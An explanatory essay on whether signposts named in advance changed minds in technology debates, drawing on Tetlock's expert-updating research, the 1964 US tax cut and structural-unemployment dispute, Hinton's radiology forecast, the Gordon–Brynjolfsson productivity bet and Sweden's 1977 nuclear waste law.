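# Did signposts named in advance change minds in technology debates?

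## What a signpost is and how to tell whether it changed a mind

In debates about technology, a signpost is an observable event or measurement that someone names in advance as evidence for or against a position. For example, an opponent of nuclear power might say, before the first plant of a new type opens, that a plant finished on budget would count against their view. A tripwire is a signpost tied in advance to an action, such as a pause, a licence or a safeguard. An AI company sets a tripwire when it promises to tighten security if a test shows that its models can help with a dangerous task. People have set signposts and tripwires for about sixty years, in debates over automation, nuclear power, genetic engineering and, most recently, AI.

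Two people who disagree about where a technology will lead in thirty years cannot settle the matter by waiting, but they can often find a signpost, a nearer event about which their predictions differ. If the event happens, one of them should revise their view. The best evidence on whether people do so comes from outside technology, from a long study of political experts.

### Signposts, forecasts and bets

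A forecast gives the probability of an event. For example, someone might give a new reactor a 40% chance of opening on budget, and the result will slightly improve or worsen their forecasting record. A signpost also links the event to a larger claim, such as that reactors of this type will soon be cheaper than gas. Forecasting researchers call a question a crux if its answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute.

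A bet attaches a payment to an event. Bettors have to agree on terms and usually on a judge, so a bet often provides a better-worded signpost than an essay does. But a loser can pay without changing their mind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued for reputational bets, in which rivals stake their confidence instead of their money. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) uses the old dispute over general intelligence as an example. Before a forecasting contest began, defenders and critics of the concept could have accepted a shared signpost by agreeing to adjust their confidence according to whether scores on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, predicted who forecast well.

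A tripwire, by contrast, can work without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a ministry has promised to drop a second reactor if the first runs 50% over budget. It may drop the second even though every official still thinks the design is good. An event can also persuade many people without changing the law.

All of this requires being able to tell whether the event occurred. A signpost triggers when the event occurs in a way that meets the signpost's stated terms. Its resolution is the ruling, by a named judge or by agreement, on whether that happened. Loose wording makes resolution impossible. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a forecast that something "might happen" could mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, a reply to their critics in Cato Unbound, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner ask for claims that pass "the clairvoyance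 test", meaning that a person who could see the future could rule on the claim without asking its maker what it meant.

### How far a belief should move

An update is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is after new evidence. Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for revising beliefs, gives the correct size of an update if the person has stated three numbers beforehand.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 30% chance to the claim that the new reactors will undercut gas within ten years. The sceptic names a signpost, the first plant opening on budget, and gives it an 80% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The signpost is four times as likely if the claim is true, so if the plant opens on budget, the sceptic's odds on the claim should rise fourfold, from 30:70 to 120:70. That is a probability of 120/190, or about 63%, which is 33 percentage points higher than before.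 This increase is the prescribed update, the change that follows by Bayes' rule from the probabilities a person stated beforehand.

All three numbers are the sceptic's own and don't depend on an enthusiast's opinion of reactors. A sceptic who stops at 35% has therefore failed to honour an earlier statement, learned something else in the meantime, or not meant the numbers in the first place.

The rule also applies when the signpost fails to appear. On the same figures, an overrun is four times likelier if the claim is false, so the sceptic should drop from 30% to just under 10%. The size of that drop depends on the probabilities themselves, not just their ratio. Had the sceptic put the chances of an on-budget opening at 40% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, still four to one, success should again raise their confidence to 63%, but failure should lower it only to 22%. So a person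 who says only "this would convince me" hasn't committed to how they would respond if the signpost failed to appear. If its appearance would raise a consistent person's confidence, its absence must lower it, if only slightly.

### What Tetlock's experts did

Tetlock's interest in this question dates from the 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. American liberals had feared that Ronald Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives had thought that it could be contained but would never change. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither side had expected such radical reforms, yet virtually everybody felt vindicated. Conservatives, for example, decided that American pressure had forced the change. The summary of Tetlock's public talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning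 structure", in which each side concludes that it was right whatever happens.

The study that followed ran for almost twenty years and became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts about such things as elections, economic growth and the risk of war. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, and the experts divided ten points among them to show how likely they thought each was. According to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, participants typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. As a group, they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance.

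Chapter 4 of the book, "Honoring Reputational Bets", is the most relevant to signposts. Tetlock asked experts to state in advance how likely an outcome was if their understanding of the situation was right, and how likely it was if that understanding was wrong. Once the outcome was known, he asked them again how confident they were in their view, and compared the change in their confidence with the change implied by their earlier estimates.

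He sorted the experts along a scale borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, to "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere. When events went against them, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs about 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs grew surer of the view that had just failed. The reactor sceptic, whose prescribed move is 33 points, would move about 20 points as a fox, to roughly 50%, and about 6 points as a hedgehog, to 36%. (Measuring the shares in logarithms of the odds, a more natural scale for Bayes' rule, gives 49% and 36%.) Other people would notice the fox's change of mind, since the fox now thinks the question a toss-up, but the hedgehog's change is small enough that it might not affect what he says in public.

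LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that hedgehogs whose forecasts came true moved 80% of the prescribed amount, and foxes 60%. Foxes fell short by about as much when their forecasts failed, but hedgehogs then moved only about a fifth of the prescribed amount. This difference compounds over time. A hedgehog who is 60% sure of a theory might meet two events, one that counts four to one in its favour and one that counts four to one against. The two should cancel and leave confidence at 60%, but with the shares that Tetlock found, it ends at about 78%.

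The whole project had 284 experts, but neither Collins nor LeCompte gives the number who took part in the exercises behind the 59% and the 19%, so those figures are best treated as rough estimates. Collins also questions what they measure. The experts were filling in a survey, probably without a model for every question, and may have given many answers without much thought. An expert who later moves too little might be stubborn, or might have been careless with the earlier numbers, and Tetlock's comparison cannot fully separate the two. The difference hardly matters to anyone who means to rely on a signpost, since the commitment failed either way. Carelessness alone also would not obviously make hedgehogs four times as responsive to good news as to bad.

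Other results are similar. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a post on economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, quotes Tetlock's finding that forecasters with more reason to be surprised kept "nearly as much confidence" in their grasp of political causes as forecasters with less. Overall, experts who called themselves at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time. In a later tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, with a different pool of forecasters, Tetlock and colleagues found that people both overreacted and underreacted to news, and that underreaction did more harm.

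According to Collins, experts almost always estimated the odds of an outcome by assuming that their own view of the world was correct. The reactor sceptic would do this by putting the chance of an on-budget opening at 20%. But the sceptic also allows a 30% chance of being wrong about reactors, in which case the chance of an on-budget opening is 80%. Weighting the two cases by their likelihood gives an overall chance of 38%. A person who has 20% in mind will find it easier to dismiss the opening as a fluke than one who has 38% in mind.

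Many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Someone who remembers expecting an event sees no reason to revise their views. Without a dated record of what they originally said, an outsider may be unable to show that the memory is wrong.

### The defences

Experts who had been wrong seldom said that they had no answer. Tetlock catalogued their answers, and LeCompte counts seven types. To see them side by side, suppose that an enthusiast for the new reactor predicted that the first plant would open on budget in 2030, and it did not. The enthusiast can say:

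- The test was unfair, because its conditions never held: "They changed the design halfway through. That wasn't the reactor I was talking about."
- An outside shock intervened: "Nobody could have foreseen the steel shortage."
- It almost happened: "They missed the budget by 4%."
- The forecast was wrong only on timing: "The second plant will do it."
- The future is unpredictable: "You can't forecast construction costs, and nobody should try."
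- It was the right mistake to make: "Better to have hoped for too much than to have starved the project of money."
- The unlikely simply occurred: "I said it was probable. Improbable things happen too."

Conditional predictions are especially open to the complaint that their conditions were not met. If a forecaster says that policy X will lead to outcome Y, and the government enacts something close to X but Y does not follow, Gardner and Tetlock note that the forecaster can insist that the real X was never tried, as participants in the 2005 study did. This is a dispute about resolution, or whether the test took place. Most of the other defences concede the facts but deny their importance. When a signpost has triggered, this is called reinterpretation, which means accepting that the event happened but denying that it bears on the claim as first stated.

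Any of the seven may be true. Steel shortages do occur, and a forecaster who gives 80% to each of many events should be wrong about one time in five. But Bayes' rule already allows for a limited amount of bad luck. If the enthusiast was 90% sure that the reactors would undercut gas, and accepts the sceptic's figures of 80% and 20% for an on-budget opening, the overrun should lower that confidence to 69%. An enthusiast who blames bad luck after dropping to 69% is being reasonable, but one who stays at 90% is counting the luck twice, because the figures already included the chance of an unlucky overrun.

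Tetlock had two better reasons to distrust the excuses than how often people made them. First, people made them selectively. Experts who had been wrong often said they were almost right, for instance because the coup against Gorbachev could have saved Soviet communism. Experts who had been right very rarely conceded that they were almost wrong, though the same coup had come just as close to proving them wrong. Collins adds that almost no one made the same excuse for a rival. Second, hedgehogs still trailed foxes in accuracy when Tetlock took the excuses at face value, giving forecasters partial credit for near misses and adjusting the scores for difficulty and for errors on the side of caution. LeCompte reports that only implausibly large allowances for near misses closed the gap.

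In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that opposing schools negotiate the terms of "Bayesian reputational bets" together, and that public scorecards give them a reason to honour the result. The scorecards are named after Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who distinguished theories that predict new facts from theories that are only patched up after each failure.

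It is uncertain whether publicity helps people change their minds. The experts in the 2005 study could admit an error without losing public standing, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, yet they still changed their views too little. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that open contests would encourage self-criticism, because participants could always soon be proved wrong and the pressure on losers would build with each round. A single signpost has no later rounds in which that pressure could build. The people with the largest audiences also have the most to lose by admitting an error, and Gardner and Tetlock observe that a famous commentator has almost nothing to gain from a fair test. Forecasters' overconfidence also rose with their media prominence, by LeCompte's account, and journalists preferred decisive hedgehogs to foxes, who qualified their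 claims. If the same holds in arguments about technology, people whose public commitments attract notice are more likely to behave like the 19% group than the 59% group.

### Four questions for each case

Outside psychology, few people attach all three numbers to a signpost. Without them no prescribed update exists, and an observer can tell whether someone moved but not whether they moved far enough. The cases that follow, from automation, nuclear power, genetic engineering and AI, therefore call for plainer questions:

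1. What event or measurement did someone name, and who named it?
2. Did it trigger, going by the original wording?
3. How did each side read the outcome?
4. Who moved?

The second and third questions need separate answers because the parties' interpretation of an event often becomes the accepted account of the original terms. Where the original text survives, it takes precedence over any later summary.

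A signpost may change the mind of the person who made the commitment, the minds of onlookers, or policy, and each can change without the others. The evidence that the person changed their mind is what they later wrote, said or estimated; paying off a bet is not enough. Onlookers have no reputation at stake in the old position, so they may change their minds even if the person who made the commitment does not. Polls, votes or the forecasts of third parties can show this. Policy changes when, for example, a legislature passes a law, a regulator refuses a licence or a company holds back a product. A government may act for reasons that have little to do with the event it cites, so the order of events and whatever else was happening at the time also matter.

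The cases were chosen from the historical record because they are well documented, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. A signpost is usually well documented when somebody prominent named it, the wording was clear and people argued over the result. Many others were quietly forgotten by the people who named them and left almost no record. This selection could bias the results in either direction. People willing to commit themselves to clear terms may be unusually willing to concede, but the disputes that left the most records may have been too bitter for anyone to do so. Tetlock could calculate rates because he chose his questions before the answers were known and followed up with the people who had answered them. Nobody did that for the technology debates of the last sixty years, so a tally of how many of these signposts changed minds would mostly reflect which cases were recorded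 and remembered.

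## Automation and jobs: the 1964 tax cut, radiologists and a productivity bet

In the early 1960s American economists disagreed about why unemployment stayed high even when business was good. The rate had averaged 4.3% in the boom of the mid-1950s, but it was 5.6% in 1962 and 1963. Some economists blamed automation and other changes in what employers needed. Others thought households and firms were not spending enough to keep everyone in work. Before Congress voted on a large tax cut, both camps predicted its effect on the unemployment rate. The cut became law in early 1964.

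### What each side predicted

The Council of Economic Advisers, three economists who advise the president, blamed weak spending for unemployment. Income tax rates dating from wartime took in more money whenever the economy recovered, and the Council argued that this "fiscal drag" stalled each recovery before it reached full employment. In October 1963 its chairman, Walter Heller, told a Senate subcommittee that a tax cut of about $11 billion would bring unemployment down to 4%, the government's interim target.

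The Council estimated that the tax cut would leave households with about $10 billion more a year and that they would spend about 93% of it. That spending would become income for other people, who would spend part of it in turn, so the Council doubled the first round to about $18 billion. It expected higher sales to prompt another $5 billion to $7 billion of investment, and doubled that too. The total came to roughly $30 billion a year, about the gap between actual output and what the economy could produce at 4% unemployment.

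Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, was a leading "structuralist". Structural unemployment is joblessness, usually long-lasting, caused by basic changes in the economy such as new technology or an industry's decline. Killingsworth thought that the post-war economy had "twisted" the demand for labour away from people with little schooling and towards the well educated. Farms were shedding workers while schools, hospitals and laboratories were hiring. The workforce was adapting, but too slowly. In *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, a 1978 address, Killingsworth (1979) recalls that he had expected a general rise in spending to cause shortages of skilled labour, and therefore inflation, before unemployment fell to 4%.

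Structuralists had little in common politically. Time's *State of Business* described William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, as one of them. According to an August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books, conservatives liked the structuralist argument because it made deficit spending look pointless, while writers on the left took automation as proof that the whole system needed drastic change.

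The two camps could also start from nearly the same calculation. Commentary's *Automation and the State* multiplied a 3.6% annual rise in output per worker by 60 million private-sector workers, and concluded that the country needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to keep employment from falling, plus 1.5 million for young people starting work. The essay in The New York Review of Books used 3% and 70 million workers, and got two million jobs plus the same 1.5 million. Commentary attributed the shortfall in jobs to new technology and the essay attributed it to slow growth under Eisenhower, so measuring the shortfall could not have shown which explanation was right.

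The tax cut offered a better test, though the original positions were closer than people later remembered. The Council wanted training programmes as well as the cut, but denied that the 4% target depended on them. Its annual report for 1963 had warned that skill shortages tended to become acute as unemployment neared 4%. Killingsworth had endorsed the tax cut, though he called it "a one-legged ladder" at a joint hearing of the Senate and the House in April 1965, printed in the U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President*. He said there that he had disagreed most sharply with two of the Council's predictions, that unemployment would fall to 4% after the cut and that it would fall furthest among the most disadvantaged workers.

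There were two signposts, and the Council had put numbers on the one about disadvantaged workers. It told the Senate that in the past, when the overall unemployment rate fell by one percentage point, the rate fell by about two points for teenagers and non-white workers, about two and a half for unskilled workers and only a quarter of a point for professionals. Neither side said how much any result would change its confidence.

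### A test the structuralists had not accepted

Economists on the Council's side also ran a test on existing data. In a 1961 study, which the Council later updated, congressional staff took the relationship between blue-collar unemployment and total unemployment from 1948 to 1957 and projected it forward. If technology had recently begun to destroy blue-collar jobs faster, blue-collar unemployment should have risen more than the old relationship implied. Between 1957 and 1962 it rose by 1.4 percentage points, less than the expected 1.7.

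Killingsworth said that economists cited the result for years as a demolition of his school, and that people mocked structuralists from public platforms. He objected that the study had refuted a theory nobody held. It assumed structuralists believed that structural unemployment had surged suddenly from mid-1957, when spending and job vacancies were already sufficient. He had claimed none of this, and said so repeatedly. One exception in the Council's figures also favoured his view, as unemployment among unskilled labourers rose by 3.0 points, more than the expected 2.6.

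The study attributed to Killingsworth's school a theory that he called a hoax. But it did test a claim made by many popular writers on automation, that machines were throwing blue-collar workers out of their jobs at a new pace. A calculation of this kind should have detected that if it had been happening. The popular writers' error was not evidence against a slower shift in the demand for education that had begun before 1957. The Council answered that argument separately, saying that any such shift had mostly ended by 1957 and might since have reversed. It noted that unemployment among college graduates had risen from 0.6% to 1.4% between 1957 and 1962.

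The MIT economist Robert Solow had tried to define a fairer test in lectures in Sweden, which a witness submitted for the record of the U.S. congressional hearing. He proposed that any unemployment that more spending removes is not structural. To find out whether structural unemployment had grown, he would compare two years with equal pressure of demand and see whether the later year had more unemployment, or more of it concentrated in particular groups. The censuses of April 1950 and April 1960 came close to meeting this condition, because the national unemployment rate was the same in both after adjusting for a change in definition. Differences in unemployment between states had narrowed over the decade, although the structural theory implied that they should have widened.

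Killingsworth had predicted inflation, however, which Solow set aside as a separate question. A boom that lowered unemployment to 4% while prices soared would therefore count against the structuralists under Solow's definition but for them under Killingsworth's prediction.

### The rate falls, and the Council claims victory

Unemployment was 5.4% when the tax cut passed in early 1964 and still about 5% at the end of that year. In 1965 it fell faster than the Council had predicted, reaching 4.1% by December. It then fell more slowly, to a low of 3.3% in early 1969.

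At the U.S. Congress hearing in April 1965, when unemployment had only just dipped below 5% and had not yet reached the target, Council member Otto Eckstein said "the day is passed" when the Council had to defend itself against the structural argument. In the same answer he accepted that there were real structural problems, above all unequal opportunity and the growing number of young workers, and said the country needed both kinds of policy.

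Heller was less conciliatory in his 1966 Harvard lectures, where he described a "textbook tax cut" and a "remarkably close fit of results to expectations", phrases that Prachowny (2000) quotes in *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*. Killingsworth counted four recent presidents of the American Economic Association among those who treated the falling unemployment rate as proof that the structuralists had been wrong, and he found the same claim in print as late as 1973.

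Prachowny is a useful judge because he criticizes the Council harshly but still thinks the tax cut worked. He estimates that it closed the $30 billion gap. But he finds it virtually impossible to match the Council's numerical predictions of 1963 with the results of 1964 and 1965, so Heller had no good basis for boasting of a close fit. He also objects to ending the assessment in 1965, since the next three years brought war spending, rising inflation and a long failure to raise taxes again.

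### Killingsworth's adjustments

In his 1978 address Killingsworth argued that the victors had credited the tax cut with everything that happened after it. Unemployment fell by 2.1 points between early 1964 and its low in 1969, and he attributed 1.6 of them to other causes:

| Cause | Effect on the rate by 1969 |
|---|---|
| The Vietnam war, which drew young men into the forces or into full-time college | 0.9 points |
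| A 1965 decision to count people on certain government work and training schemes as employed, plus the growth of those schemes | 0.5 points |
| Further changes of definition in 1967 | 0.2 points |

Without these, he concluded, unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9%.

This is a good reply to anyone who cited the 3.3% of 1969, but a weaker one to the Council, which in 1963 spoke of reaching 4% over two or three years and expected the full effects of the cut to show by 1966. By the end of 1965 unemployment had fallen by 1.3 of the 2.1 points. The definitions of 1967 came too late to contribute to that fall. The United States sent its first combat units to Vietnam only in March 1965, and its forces there kept growing until early 1969, so most of the war's 0.9 points must also have come after 1965.

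Killingsworth gave no adjustments for 1965. If we guess that half the effect of the government schemes and a quarter of the effect of the war had arrived by December of that year, unemployment without them would have been about 4.6%. That would be a fall of 0.8 points since the tax cut, and the Council's signpost required 1.4. On the official figures, unemployment came very close to meeting the signpost on time. On any reasonable adjustment, the Council was partly right, and the structuralists' prediction that the rate would stick well above 4% looks better than it did to most economists in 1966.

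Killingsworth's 0.9 points cover only the effect of the draft and college enrolment, which removed young men from the count of people looking for work. That effect is not evidence about whether spending creates jobs. But the war also brought large orders for weapons and supplies. The Council had argued from the start that any kind of demand would reduce unemployment, and had pointed out that the rate was 1.2% at one point in the Second World War. The essay in The New York Review of Books quoted an economist who asked whether anyone believed that unemployment would persist through another war like the one in Korea. To the extent that military orders lowered unemployment, they undermined the claim that a tax cut was enough but supported the underlying theory that more demand creates jobs.

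Killingsworth also answered this. At the U.S. Congress hearing, he said that the Second World War had put people to work by multiplying the output of industries such as shipbuilding ten or twenty times, which let employers break skilled jobs into simple ones, and by paying for an enormous training effort. He said a 10% rise in production would not have the same effect. Nat Weinberg, an economist with the car workers' union, replied that employers had trained people because high demand made it profitable. In 1978 Killingsworth reported that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries, and that fewer less-educated men had work in 1969 than in 1965 despite the boom.

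Shortages of skilled labour did appear before unemployment reached 4%, as Killingsworth had expected. Arthur Burns, who had chaired the Council under Eisenhower, reviewed the argument in a lecture in November 1965, when unemployment was nearly 4.5%. In the published version, *The Problem of Unemployment* (Burns, 1969), he describes "a sort of dual economy" with persistent shortages of skilled labour and a surplus of unskilled labour. Average overtime in manufacturing had risen to 3.4 hours a week, from 2.6 in the boom of 1956–57. Unemployment still fell to 4% despite the shortages, and serious inflation came afterwards.

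The other signpost got much less attention, although it was closer to the point in dispute. Burns found that by the spring of 1965 unemployment among married men was back to its level of 1956–57. Among teenagers and non-white workers it was still above its 1956–57 level, and the gap had not narrowed that year. This favours Killingsworth but does not settle the dispute, because the Council had predicted how many points each group's unemployment rate would fall. A group's rate can fall by more points than any other's and still be higher than it was eight years earlier.

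### How official opinion turned

Unemployment rose when the war wound down. In March 1970 the economist Herbert Stein, speaking for the Nixon administration, called an increase to about 4% "transitional". An average of 2.8 million people had been out of work in 1969, and Killingsworth put the average for the 1970s up to 1978 at 5.7 million. In July 1978 the Council's chairman told reporters that the data increasingly showed a need for policies aimed at specific structural problems. Unemployment was then 5.7%, compared with 5.6% when Heller told the Senate that structural problems would be no obstacle.

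The government put more money into manpower programmes after the diagnosis changed. In 1963 the Council wanted a tax cut about a hundred times the size of the main federal training budget of about $130 million. By 1978 the government was spending about $12 billion a year on manpower programmes, while Congress debated a tax cut of $15 billion to $20 billion.

Killingsworth and a few others had argued throughout that the war was hiding the problem. He could have claimed the credit, but he strongly doubted that their persistence had mattered, and cited the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's remark that the enemy of conventional wisdom is the march of events. He wrote as someone who felt vindicated, but he is easier to believe on this point because he was playing down his own importance.

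The events that persuaded Washington in the 1970s were no better a test of the structural view than those of 1965. Oil prices rose sharply and there was a deep recession, either of which would have raised unemployment whatever was happening to the demand for skills. Killingsworth himself said that the totals did not prove his theory, and relied on the pattern of who was out of work. Officials still took the rise in unemployment as support for the structural view, after treating the earlier fall, which was also confounded, as a refutation of it.

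Some people changed position for reasons that the statistics alone don't explain. By 1978 politicians on the right were citing the success of the 1964 tax cut to support a far larger one, worth about $120 billion over three years. According to Killingsworth, some economists who had championed the 1964 cut were now saying what he had argued for a decade, that it had not been so effective and that other things had been happening in the 1960s.

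Burns had shifted earlier and more gradually. At the start of the decade, according to Time, he considered most unemployment cyclical and expected the rate to fall to 4% within 15 to 18 months if the economy recovered well. By late 1965 he still thought weak demand was a major cause, but he also believed that even if spending had been as strong as in 1956–57, unemployment would have been higher than it was then. He saw the two schools drawing together, partly because the structuralists' evidence had made an impression and partly because their training schemes required spending, which economists who wanted a larger government budget welcomed.

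The 4% unemployment target also changed. Herren's *The Council of Economic Advisers' View of the Full-Employment Unemployment Rate* traces how later Councils revised the figure and came to identify full employment with the "natural rate", roughly the lowest unemployment that the economy can sustain without rising inflation. The most commonly accepted reason for the revision was that the workforce's mix of ages, sexes and education levels had changed. Accepting this reason meant conceding that extra spending could not hold unemployment at 4%, but it meant conceding little about automation. Solow, on the other side of the argument, had warned in the 1960s that a younger workforce would push the rate up.

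### Radiologists

A forecast about one occupation should be easier to judge than a forecast about a whole economy. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

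The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in 2026, and the profession has grown. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, up 48% in ten years. Hospitals bought the software, which could match or beat specialists on some kinds of scan in tests. But doctors were ordering more scans, and radiologists also do much besides reading images, such as advising other doctors and carrying out procedures.

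Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He conceded more than most of Tetlock's experts did, although being wrong only about timing was also one of their standard defences. He kept his larger view of AI, which may be reasonable, since his clearest mistake was about employment. He had assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if a machine could read scans better. The number of radiologists depends on how many scans doctors order, who is legally responsible for a diagnosis and what else radiologists do, so it was a poor measure of how good the software had become. It was still the right measure for a student choosing a career, and anyone who took his advice in 2016 missed a decade of rising pay.

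### The productivity bet

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford chose a measure for their productivity bet that is as broad as the one in the 1963 dispute. Gordon has long argued that no recent invention compares with electricity, the combustion engine or indoor plumbing, and that growth will stay slow. Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise growth after a delay, because firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before the benefits show up in the statistics.

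Their wager is registered with Long Bets, a website for public bets whose stakes go to charity. Brynjolfsson wins if labour productivity (output per hour worked) in American private business outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Otherwise Gordon wins. Because the wording is exact and the numbers come from the government, neither man can easily dispute the result.

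Just over halfway through, the bet was nearly even. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put average productivity growth between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2025 at 1.8% a year. In the Financial Times in February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, roughly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the gains from AI had begun to show. In a 2022 paper with Hassan Sayed, Gordon had linked an earlier spurt to the pandemic, when firms quickly laid off workers and many service industries moved to working from home. Each man's explanation fits what he believed when he made the bet.

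The pandemic may yet decide the outcome of the bet. The period it covers begins with the quarter in which the pandemic reached the United States. The layoffs that followed were heaviest in restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low, so average productivity rose as those workers dropped out of the figures, even if no one had become more productive. Much of this rise reversed when they returned, but any part that lasted, for instance because of remote work, will count in Brynjolfsson's favor even though it isn't evidence about AI.

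### One statistic with many causes

A number like this can settle a bet. It can also provide evidence in a dispute about technology, but other influences on the number weaken that evidence unevenly. Suppose an economist in 1963 gives the Council's theory a 50% chance of being right. She thinks that if only the tax cut could affect unemployment, the rate would have a 90% chance of reaching 4% under the Council's theory and a 10% chance under Killingsworth's. In that case, seeing the rate reach 4% should raise her confidence in the Council's theory from 50% to 90%.

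Now suppose she realises that there is also an even chance of a war that would drive unemployment to 4% whichever theory is right. The chance of reaching 4% becomes 95% under the Council's theory and 55% under Killingsworth's. If she learns only that the rate reached 4%, her confidence in the Council should rise to about 63%. If unemployment stays high, her confidence should fall to 10%, just as it would have without the possibility of war, because the chances of that result are now 5% and 45%, still one to nine.

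So the structuralists would have had a strong case if unemployment had stayed at 5% through a tax cut and a war, but the Council's success deserved much less celebration than it got. The productivity bet can't give either side such a strong case, because outside events can push productivity up or down. Brynjolfsson could lose because of a recession or a trade war even if AI does all that he expects, and Gordon could lose because of a lucky decade.

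Measuring something closer to the disagreement usually works better than adding conditions such as "provided there is no war". With a long list of conditions, the test will probably never take place, or the loser will say it didn't. For radiology, the measure might be the accuracy of software on ordinary hospital scans. For productivity, it might be whether the industries that adopted AI early pulled ahead of similar ones that waited.

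In the 1960s both sides knew that closer measurement would mean comparing job vacancies with the number of unemployed. If workers lacked the right skills, there should be many unfilled jobs alongside the unemployed, and if spending was too low there should be few. Burns said this comparison could in principle settle the dispute, Solow described how to do it, and the Council supported a proposal to collect the data. The country had no national figures on vacancies at the time, only a count of help-wanted advertisements in newspapers in 33 cities. The monthly survey of job openings that economists now use for this purpose began in December 2000.

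## Nuclear power in Sweden: the 1977 law requiring safe waste disposal

The Stipulation Act, which the Swedish parliament passed in April 1977, barred anyone from loading fuel into a new nuclear reactor until its owner had shown how and where to dispose of the waste with complete safety. Members of the government that wrote this condition into law disagreed about what would satisfy it, whereas both sides in the American tax cut debate agreed on what the unemployment rate was.

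### A condition that held a coalition together

The Social Democrats lost the 1976 election after 44 years in government. They had planned 13 reactors, and five were running. Thorbjörn Fälldin, the leader of the Centre Party, had promised during the campaign to phase out nuclear power by 1985. He became prime minister in a coalition with the Conservatives and the Liberals, who both wanted the new reactors to start.

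Fälldin let one finished reactor, Barsebäck 2, start up, and in return the coalition promised a law setting special conditions for the rest. This account comes from Anshelm's (2006) history of the Swedish waste debate, *Från energiresurs till kvittblivningsproblem*, which the industry's waste company commissioned.

The law gave reactor owners two options. They could sign a contract for reprocessing, which separates reusable uranium and plutonium from spent fuel, and then deal with the highly radioactive waste left over, or they could dispose of the spent fuel without reprocessing it. Either way, the owner must have "demonstrated how and where an absolutely safe final storage" could be achieved, according to the unofficial translation in KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979). The Swedish phrase translated as "absolutely safe", *helt säker*, means "completely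 safe". The clause did not specify a maximum radiation dose, a time period or a standard of proof, and it left the ruling to the government.

Another clause gave the government a financial reason to grant permission. *Svensk kärnenergi* (Blomstrand 2005), a legal history, notes that an owner who was refused permission could claim compensation for money already spent under earlier permits. Several reactors were already finished or half built, so refusing permission would have cost the state a great deal.

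### What each side expected

The Centre Party expected the law to work as a ban, because no one had shown how to store the waste with complete safety. The Conservatives and Liberals expected it to speed up work on a method that a government commission had already outlined. When the coalition presented its bill in December 1976, Jonas Norrby, the head of the state power company Vattenfall, said that the company had always worked under such conditions and that construction could continue. Fälldin said that the waste problem had no solution, and that companies would be rash to build reactors that would probably never get permission to run.

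Fälldin had reason to leave the question to experts, because he would have lost a vote in parliament, where most members, including the Social Democrats, supported the reactors. According to Anshelm, his only hope was that independent scientists would find that the condition had not been met.

Lars Norberg, an engineer who had left the reactor builder ASEA, warned in December 1976 that the bill would let a few pro-nuclear technical experts decide the future of nuclear power. He also said that many people might not want a nuclear-powered society even with a perfect solution to the waste problem. Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, called the bill "the emperor's new clothes" and expected it to change nothing.

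The energy researchers Thomas Johansson and Peter Steen later pointed out that "demonstrated" had at least three meanings. Some experts would accept credible calculations, others wanted experiments, and others wanted years of practical trials. People also disagreed about what "safe" meant. Kåre Hannerz, an engineer at ASEA, argued that at worst a few people would receive a small dose of radiation in several hundred thousand years, and that anyone would call such a result sensationally good for waste from coal or oil. Gustaf Jonnergård of the Centre Party replied, in effect, that no one could guarantee anything for thousands of years, because no one could foresee how society would be organised.

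Jonnergård interpreted the law's condition in a way that no evidence could ever have met, while Norrby interpreted it in a way that the industry had met before the law passed. Neither had named a result that would have surprised him.

### The industry's plan

The power companies set up a project called KBS, short for the Swedish for "nuclear fuel safety", and spent 40 million kronor on it in a little over a year. Its first report, KBS-1, came out in December 1977 and dealt with waste from reprocessing. The plan had these steps:

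1. A plant in France or Britain would reprocess the spent fuel, melt the remaining waste into glass and seal it in steel cylinders.
2. The cylinders would return to Sweden in the 1990s and stay in a store for about 30 years, while their heat fell by half.
3. Workers would encase each cylinder in ten centimetres of lead and six millimetres of titanium.
4. They would lower it into a hole in the floor of a tunnel, 500 metres down in hard rock, and pack the hole with quartz sand and clay.

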